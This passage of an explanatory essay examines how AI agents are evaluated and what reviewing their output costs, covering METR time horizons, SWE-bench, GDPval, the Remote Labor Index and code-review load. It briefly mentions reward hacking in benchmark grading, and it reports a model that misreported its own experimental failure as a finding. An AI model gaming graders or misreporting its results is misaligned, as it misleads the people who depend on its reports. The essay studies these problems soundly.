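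Cigna has said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost services that patients have already received. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company called the lawsuit over PxDx "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through the process.

The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's physicians used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Six people were suing then, but only two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Judge Dale Drozd found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Cigna had supported its argument with an affidavit from one of its doctors.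 Patients can't easily challenge a process when they can't tell whether it handled their claim.

Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked to move the plaintiffs' class certification brief to October 29, 2026, with the last reply due in March 2027. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

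Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity and to consider the patient's own medical history. But a signature doesn't show whether the clinician read that history, so a regulator would also need records of which files the clinician opened and for how long.

### Rating office staff by how much AI they use

Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in April 2025 that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. That June, Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had asked managers to consider AI use when assessing employees because it was "no longer optional". Meta planned to assess employees on "AI-driven impact" from 2026.

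The simplest measure is a count of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that AI companies bill for. In April 2026 The Information reported that Meta employees were competing on an internal leaderboard that ranked them by token use. Employees may reasonably suspect that managers look at the leaderboard, even though it is not a formal rating.

Token counts have much the same flaw as "percent tape time" at General Electric's Lynn plant, because they measure how much the machine runs. Suppose three programmers fix the same bug:

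| What the programmer does | Tokens used |
|---|---|
| Spots the mistake and corrects one line by hand | 0 |
| Gives an AI agent a precise description of the mistake | 30,000 |
| Gives the agent a vague request and lets it try all afternoon | 2,000,000 |

If all three fixes work, the programmer who spotted the mistake probably did the best job and comes last on the leaderboard.

Employees can easily inflate their token count by asking an agent to summarize files nobody needs. They have less chance than warehouse workers to contest a token target, because the California and New York quota laws cover only warehouses. Unlike a target for matching a forecast, a token target doesn't penalize employees for disagreeing with the machine. A programmer who rejects an agent's work and asks for another attempt will score higher. The pressure comes earlier, when employees decide whether a job needs AI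 at all.

Most public evidence about these ratings comes from memos and press reports, which contain little information about whether the work improved. The companies' reasoning is sensible up to a point. Lütke argued that using AI well is a skill people have to practice, and some employees won't try a new tool without a push. Meta said it aimed to reward what people achieved with AI, which is better than rewarding use. But its managers would have to judge how much of an achievement was due to AI, which is much harder than looking up a token count.

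### When a fixed target is fairer

The alternative to a machine-set target is often a supervisor's discretion, which can be worse. Before the 1964 walkout at Lynn, managers were quietly paying some operators more than others for the same work. A published rate at least applies equally to people the supervisor likes and dislikes. Reviewers' discretion can be uneven too. In HHS OIG's figures, insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4 percent to 23 percent, although all had to cover what traditional Medicare covers. Differences between patients may explain some of that gap, but a consistent tool might help narrow it.

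Workers can also challenge a target once they know what it is. A California warehouse picker can compare 90 days of scans with the written quota and show that nobody could meet it without skipping breaks. The patients suing UnitedHealth waited almost 28 months for an order to release the coordinators' performance records, and those records may still not become public.

Disclosure helps a reviewer less when their target is to agree with a machine. A coordinator who knows about the 1 percent target still has a reason to end a stay on the projected day. An insurer that wanted consistency could instead have a second clinician review a sample of cases against Medicare's coverage rules, without seeing the forecast. Coordinators could then depart from the forecast without missing their target, as long as they applied the rules correctly.

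## What do evaluations of AI agents count, and what do they leave out?

Researchers usually evaluate an AI agent against work that people have done, whereas naviHealth employees reportedly had to match a machine's forecast. Most evaluations count how often the agent's finished output passes a check. They leave out much of the human work before the agent starts, such as deciding what needs doing and writing clear instructions, and most of the work afterward, when someone has to decide whether the output is good enough to use.

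These omissions tend to make agents look closer to replacing people than they are, though some make agents look worse. Newer evaluations that use expert judges and paid projects leave out less than those that rely on automatic tests.

### An evaluation, step by step

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of coding agents, uses real problems from open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. Each project has maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the official version. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has its own set of tasks and describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In both cases people do a good deal of the work:

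1. Choose the tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, SWE-bench Verified includes only problems whose fixes the maintainers had merged. So someone had already decided that each problem was real, worth fixing and possible to fix.
2. Write the instructions. SWE-bench Verified reuses the descriptions that people posted when they reported the problems. OpenAI notes that people wrote these for each other, often as part of a long exchange, so the description and the tests don't always fit together. METR makes its tasks "self-contained and well-specified", which means its designers have done the clarifying in advance.
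3. Supply the files. In SWE-bench Verified the agent gets the project's code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't have to work out which project the problem is in or ask a colleague for access.
4. Run the agent. METR's researchers connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They adjust the scaffold on a few practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each test task, with limits on time and tokens. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repair, so the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.
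5. Grade the output. SWE-bench Verified runs two sets of tests, one that the old code failed and one that it passed, to see whether the agent fixed the problem without breaking anything else. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without properly doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people decide whether to change the scores.
6. Compare the result with human work. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified has no timed comparison, but its tests come from fixes that human programmers wrote.

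Evaluators have good reasons to leave most of this work out of the score. When METR's staff restart a failed run, they are usually repairing their own equipment, so the agent shouldn't lose points. Clear instructions also make the comparison fair, since METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agent.

An agent's score can be misread as the share of a job it can do. A programmer might spend an hour working out what a customer's complaint means and ten minutes changing the code. An evaluation that starts from a clear description covers only the ten minutes. Machine shops added an allowance to the tape time for loading and delays, but an agent's pass rate has no such allowance. METR's original tasks also never required an agent to go back and forth with a person, although most projects that take people months require it.

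### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the time horizon to express agents' abilities in human terms. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, where "length" means how long the task takes a human expert. METR finds it in four steps:

1. It pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took 2 hours and 8 hours, that is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
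2. It runs the agent on every task and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If b is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long. An agent with a horizon of four hours would then have these chances:

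| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

On the same curve, the agent would reach a 99 percent success rate only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But an employer who wants to stop checking an agent's work probably cares more about a 99 percent success rate than a 50 percent one.

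An agent with a four-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for those, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

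### How good are the human times?

METR's human testers average about five years of relevant experience, but they come to each task as outsiders. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long the work would take someone who does it every day. Suppose a contractor needs four hours to fix a bug, including three to learn how the program is organized. The program's regular maintainer might need only one. Because the horizon doesn't account for what the maintainer already knows, an agent's fix counts as four hours of work even though it saves the maintainer only one.

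METR's choice to average only the successful human attempts makes agents look worse, because a task that defeated several people can still get a short time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The human times also vary a lot from person to person. A systematic error as large as that variation would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of four hours could be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours.

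The growth trend in time horizons is much more robust than the estimates of their length. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whichever method was used. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

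### From 50 minutes to a work week

In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks and people had often guessed how long those would take a human instead of measuring it. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

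METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

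Some of the new tasks call for judgment, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design could clear that bar without being useful to METR.

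METR has good reason to study agents working alone, since it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. Because these evaluations leave out human help, the time horizon is a better measure of what an agent could do unsupervised than of how much of someone's job it could take over.

### GDPval and the blind comparison

OpenAI's GDPval relies on a professional's opinion instead of an automatic test. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, in nine sectors that make up a large part of the American economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and each takes an expert seven hours on average.

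According to Epoch AI, a judge who is an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled results, such as spreadsheets or presentations, one produced by a model and the other by a human expert. The judge ranks the two results, and the model gets a win, a tie or a loss.

Such a judge can mark down a slide for being confusing or a letter for being tactless, faults that an automatic test would probably miss. The blinding also keeps the judge from favoring people or machines on principle, though a model's writing style may sometimes reveal which work is its own.

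GDPval's leaderboard reports both how often a model beats the professionals and how often it beats or ties them, and the two figures can differ widely. A model that wins 35 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 35 scores 35 percent on the first measure and 65 percent on the second, and someone could truthfully cite either figure as its result.

A win rate also leaves out how serious each loss is. Suppose two models each tie 90 comparisons and lose 10, one because its charts are slightly plain and the other because it made up sales figures. They get the same score, but an employer could safely use only the first model's work without checking all of it.

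In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models to become more useful in practice as they make progress on GDPval. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that a model could do a digital job from end to end. For example, an accountant may have to find out that a client has forgotten to send something, but such matters are usually settled before a model sees a GDPval task.

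### The Remote Labor Index and paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether a customer would pay for the result. Its designers, at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the original work took more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

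An agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects for which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reported an automation rate of 2.5 percent for the best agent, which is six projects out of 240. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced much higher scores for three newer models with better scaffolding. The Decoder gives the figures:

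| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

The top score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, so the 2.5 percent figure is outdated evidence that agents can't do freelance work.

The automation rate probably understates how useful the agents are. If an agent finishes nine-tenths of an animation and gets the ending wrong, the project counts as a failure. A freelancer might fix the ending in two hours instead of spending 25 on the whole animation, but the score doesn't include that saving. An evaluation would have to test the freelancer and the agent together to measure it.

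The score also leaves out some of the freelancer's work. The client had already decided the project was worth paying for, written a brief and gathered the files. Many freelancers also spend time finding clients and talking them out of bad ideas, which an agent doesn't have to do here.

### Code that passes the tests but that nobody would merge

METR (2026) examined whether agents' code that passes automatic tests is also usable. According to The Decoder, four experienced maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and would have refused to merge about half of those that had passed the tests. This suggests that if an agent scores 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would accept its work on only about 30 percent of the problems.

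Maintainers are inconsistent too, so the researchers needed to know how often they would reject good code. According to LeadDev, the researchers mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which changes those were. If the maintainers approved 70 percent of the human changes and 35 percent of the agents' passing changes, for example, dividing 35 by 70 would give 50 percent, a fairer estimate of the agents' quality than 35 percent. METR's finding of about half already includes this adjustment.

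An automatic test can show that a program returns the right answer after a change, but it usually won't show whether the next programmer can understand the change or whether it duplicates code elsewhere in the project. Maintainers care about both because they will have to work with the code for years.

METR notes several limits to this result. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments from the maintainer and try again. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only a small revision. The agents were also from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share could be quite different for the models of late 2026. But a revision requires a maintainer to read the code and explain what is wrong with it, and the original score doesn't include that work.

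Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI found that tests sometimes check for one particular fix and may reject another correct one. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have some flaw. These flaws lower agents' scores a little, but much less than counting the maintainers' objections would.

### New models at real work

Epoch AI gave models its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it uses for staff. The models had to find some of the context that many benchmarks supply. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on the grading lists. Epoch would still have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task.

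A model that meets 65 percent of the items can complete far fewer than 65 percent of the tasks. If a task had ten requirements and the model had a 65 percent chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only about 1 percent of the time (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). Real requirements aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher, but an employer can't work out from the average score alone how many tasks are finished.

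GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check could easily confirm that GPT-6 Astra had run the experiment and written up the results, but someone who understood the experiment had to notice that the finding was wrong.

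In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's employee standard. The test is tough partly because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the office's work.

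In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured agents on work that its employees assigned. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The kind of task made a big difference. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

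The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time on benchmarks and in real work. For September 2026, Naam estimates a length of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes for real work.

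Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from a different index of benchmark scores, not from METR's own measurements. Matching the same models on both sides reduces the ratio to 33. Naam also addresses the objection that employees may give agents some tasks nobody could complete. On messy work, the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. If OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 46 percent of those that take two to four hours, task length explains much less than it does in the curve for the four-hour agent. Naam has good grounds for doubting that METR's horizon applies to office work, but a single ratio exaggerates how precisely anyone knows the difference.

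### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared what benchmarks test with the work that Americans do. As the article *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* explains, they collected more than 10,000 examples from 43 agent benchmarks. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched each example to computer-based work activities in the government's database of occupations. The researchers then compared the results with employment and pay:

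| Occupations | Benchmark examples | US workers | Total annual pay | Examples per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | 61 |

Computer occupations had about 27 times as many benchmark examples per worker as management. Together, the 43 benchmarks covered only 56.5 percent of the computer-based work activities. GDPval covered the most of any single benchmark, at 47.8 percent.

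The number of examples is a crude measure, since ten good management tasks could be more informative than a thousand similar coding problems. The matching also relied on a fairly old model, but matching errors are unlikely to account for a 27-fold difference. The benchmarks have the fewest examples for work that consists largely of deciding what other people should do and whether they have done it well, partly because such decisions are hard to grade. If a manager cancels a project that would have failed, for example, there may be no output to score.

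Evaluation designers favor coding because they know the field, the tasks already exist online, and a computer can check thousands of answers overnight. Developers can also train models on tasks that a computer can check, which helps explain why models have improved so quickly at coding and mathematics. To gather as much evidence about management, an evaluator would have to pay many experts, who would often disagree.

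### When a computer can check everything that was asked

Automatic checks can be very good in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language designed for writing proofs.

A proof that Lean accepts holds for every case in the theorem, whereas a software test covers only the cases someone thought to try. People still have to check that the theorem as written in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. Once they have, nobody needs to read the proof to know that the theorem is true.

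Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether a person can learn anything from it. Suppose an AI system writes two correct proofs of the same theorem, one with ten million lines and the other with fifty thousand. Lean accepts both, but a mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true would much rather have the shorter one.

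## Who is charged for checking and correcting an agent's work?

A mathematician can rely on a proof without paying anyone to read it if the proof checker Lean accepts it. With most other work, someone has to check what an agent produced, redo the parts that are wrong, and deal with any faults the reviewer missed. Comparisons of agents with people often count only the agent's computing costs, which can be as little as 1 percent of the full cost. Reviewers, volunteers and customers may bear much of the rest.

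Agents can still be cheaper once all costs are counted, but the advantage is often closer to 2 to 1 than to 100 to 1. It depends mostly on how often the agent fails and who notices the failures.

### The full cost of a delegated task

Suppose a person who costs $80 an hour takes three hours to write a report, for a total of $240. An agent can write the report for $2 of computing, so it is 120 times cheaper on running cost alone.

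But 30 percent of the agent's reports are unusable, so a reviewer on the same wage spends half an hour checking every report, which costs $40. If the reviewer catches every bad report and a person rewrites it, the average cost is 2 + 40 + (0.30 × 240) = $114 per report. A person's report, at $240, now costs about 2.1 times as much as the agent's.

Reviewers also miss things. Suppose a third of the bad reports get past them, and each of these escaped defects costs $1,000 to put right. The full cost of delegating the task is then

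C = a + r + f(1 − m)H + fmD

where a is the cost of running the agent, r is the cost of review, f is the agent's failure rate, m is the share of failures the reviewer misses, H is the cost of a person doing the task, and D is the cost of an escaped defect.

| Cost | Average per task | Who may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $2 | The team that delegates the task |
| Review | $40 | Another team, or a volunteer |
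| Redoing rejected work (20% × $240) | $48 | Whoever takes over the task |
| Escaped defects (10% × $1,000) | $100 | Customers, or the staff who help them |
| Total | $190 | |

People make mistakes too. If 2 percent of their reports contain a $1,000 defect, the person's full cost is $260, about 1.4 times the agent's. (The rewritten reports would also have a few defects, but these add only $4.) Skipping the review would save $40 but let every failure through, raising the agent's total to $302, which in this example is more than the person's.

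The team that delegates the work may see only part of this cost. If the agent failed 80 percent of the time, using it would cost the company about $437 a task, far more than having a person do the work. But a team that paid only for running the agent and redoing the rejected work would spend $130 instead of $240, so it would have good reason to keep delegating. Defense plants made a similar mistake when they left programming off their worksheets for NC machines.

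### Which costs matter as computing gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

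If the agent's running cost fell 13-fold, from $2 to about 15 cents, the agent would go from 120 times cheaper than the person to 1,560 times cheaper by that measure. But its full cost would fall only from $190 to about $188.

Estimates of the price trend vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. For this task the disagreement hardly matters, since even free computing would save only $2. Halving the other inputs saves much more:

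| Input halved | Agent's full cost | Person's full cost | Agent is cheaper by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $190 | $260 | 1.4 times |
| Running cost, to $1 | $189 | $260 | 1.4 times |
| Review cost, to $20 | $170 | $260 | 1.5 times |
| Share of failures missed, to a sixth | $152 | $260 | 1.7 times |
| Cost of an escaped defect, to $500 | $140 | $250 | 1.8 times |
| Failure rate, to 15% | $116 | $260 | 2.2 times |

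The inputs that matter most are also the hardest to know. A company gets a bill for computing and can time its reviewers, but it learns about a defect that review missed only when someone runs into it. If each missed defect cost more than $1,875, the person would be cheaper than the agent.

The failure rate also varies a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents failed 21 percent of its checks on training runs and 75 percent of its complex coding tasks for inference. In the example, the agent is 1.8 times cheaper than the person at the first rate and about 1.6 times more expensive at the second.

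For the same reason, the cheapest model can cost more overall. An agent that costs $20 to run but fails only 15 percent of the time has a full cost of $134, $56 less than the $2 agent. If agents become reliable enough, a company can also save on review. In the example, checking every report stops being worth $40 once the failure rate drops below about 8 percent. If an escaped defect cost $10,000, the failure rate would have to drop below about 0.6 percent.

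### How benchmarks report cost

Running cost can be large enough to matter when developers ignore it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents in *AI Agents That Matter* on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, and found that agents of similar accuracy could differ almost a hundredfold in cost. An elaborate agent called LATS cost over 50 times as much as a simple method that asked the model again, with a little more randomness, whenever its program failed the tests. The simple method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. If the report-writing agent cost $200 to run instead of $2, its full cost would be $388, well above the person's.

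The developers of these agents had not reported running cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting it next to accuracy, along with the number of tokens, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. This helps someone choose between two agents, but running cost is only part of the full cost.

OpenAI's researchers went further with GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, added the cost of review and of redoing rejected work, using much the same formula as above but without escaped defects. On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. The table gives the professional's cost divided by the cost of using the model, so a figure below 1 means that the model made the work more expensive:

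| Model | How often its work beat the professional's | Running cost only | One try, then a person redoes it | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The ranking by running cost reverses when the cost of review is added. GPT-4o goes from the best value to the worst, because an expert would have to review about eight attempts, at $86 each, to find a good one.

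These models are now old, and a newer one that won more often would save more. But as long as an expert reviews every task, at $86 each, even a free model that never failed would be only about 4.2 times cheaper than the professional.

Some of the assumptions understate how much money the models save. The formula assumes that a person redoes any work that doesn't beat the professional's, even if it is usable. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a company redid only that 29 percent, GPT-5 would be about 2.4 times cheaper than the professional instead of 1.18 times.

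Escaped defects also belong in the calculation. In the same ratings, experts judged roughly 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. These made up about 1.8 percent of all tasks. If each of these failures did $10,000 of damage and reviewers missed them all, the damage would average $183 a task, which would cancel most of the saving. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes.

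### METR's trials with experienced developers

An experiment can avoid some of these assumptions by timing people as they work with and without AI. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025, randomly allowing AI for some tasks and forbidding it for others. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the design, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. When allowed to use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

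Developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). For someone who costs $80 an hour, an extra 19 percent on a three-hour task comes to about $46, many times the $2 running cost in the example.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, and the result shouldn't be used to judge current agents. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these raw results:

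| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second trial's results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI would have helped with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found speedups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the context, and about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favor large effects.

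Agents also made it difficult to say how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and records an hour for each task, the record shows three hours of labor instead of one. Developers can also record too little time if they count only the minutes spent typing instructions and forget the time spent reading the results.

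Neither trial would show whether the finished work gave other people more to do. To find that out, researchers have to follow the code after the developer submits it.

### Twice as many changes to review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague or maintainer reviews before merging. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

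The company reached the target in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers didn't reach it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the target's announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The company measured success by merged pull requests per engineer, which reflected the extra output but not the change in who checked it.

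The share of changes that the company later reverted stayed flat, which is good evidence that less human review did not quickly lead to broken software. Some of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it well enough. But the company made twice as many changes, so it also reverted about twice as many. Reverts also don't include faults that nobody has found yet, or code that works but is hard to maintain.

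Evidence from other companies and from open-source projects is mixed:

- *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing developers' work. Faros found that the median time in review was 441.5 percent longer when companies used AI most than when they used it least, and that 31.3 percent more pull requests went through with no review. Other things probably changed between those periods as well.
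- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones in every month of the study. Agents' pull requests were less likely to get any review, but the gap was shrinking.
- Zhong and colleagues, whose work Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, summarize, analyzed 278,790 review conversations. People went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

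Maintainers can merge some changes quickly and still have a heavy review load if they approve those changes with little scrutiny and spend longer on the rest. A quick merge could mean that the change was simple and good, or that nobody looked at it closely, and it's impossible to tell which from the merge time alone.

### Sending the cost back to the author

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries with code review experience. Most didn't reject a change just because AI had written it. They wanted to know why the author had made the change and how they had tested it, and who would maintain it after it was merged. When an author can't answer these questions, the reviewer has to work out the answers, even if the code turns out to be correct. Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt".

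The imbalance is worst in open-source projects, where a stranger can spend $2 on an agent and send the result to a volunteer. Some projects now require contributors to do more of the work themselves. Hora and Robbes, also cited in the survey, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. About three-quarters of these required human involvement, and half required contributors to disclose AI use. Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts code changes only from its own maintainers.

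These rules protect reviewers' time, but they can also keep out people who would have become good contributors. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, Afroz and colleagues estimated that projects merged one-time contributors' work 18 percent less often than they would have without the influx of AI-generated code, though some of that work may have been worse.

A project can instead give the review to another AI system. So far this seems to have shifted the work more than reduced it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Afterward, maintainers reviewed about 14 percent more comments per pull request and 10 percent more pull requests, though part of the increase came from contributors submitting more. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*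 (2026), developers who used AI review were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. That is only a correlation, and teams with the heaviest load may have been the first to try AI review.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

A scientist may need months in the laboratory to find out whether a promising hypothesis is true, whereas software teams can at least run automatic tests. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research.

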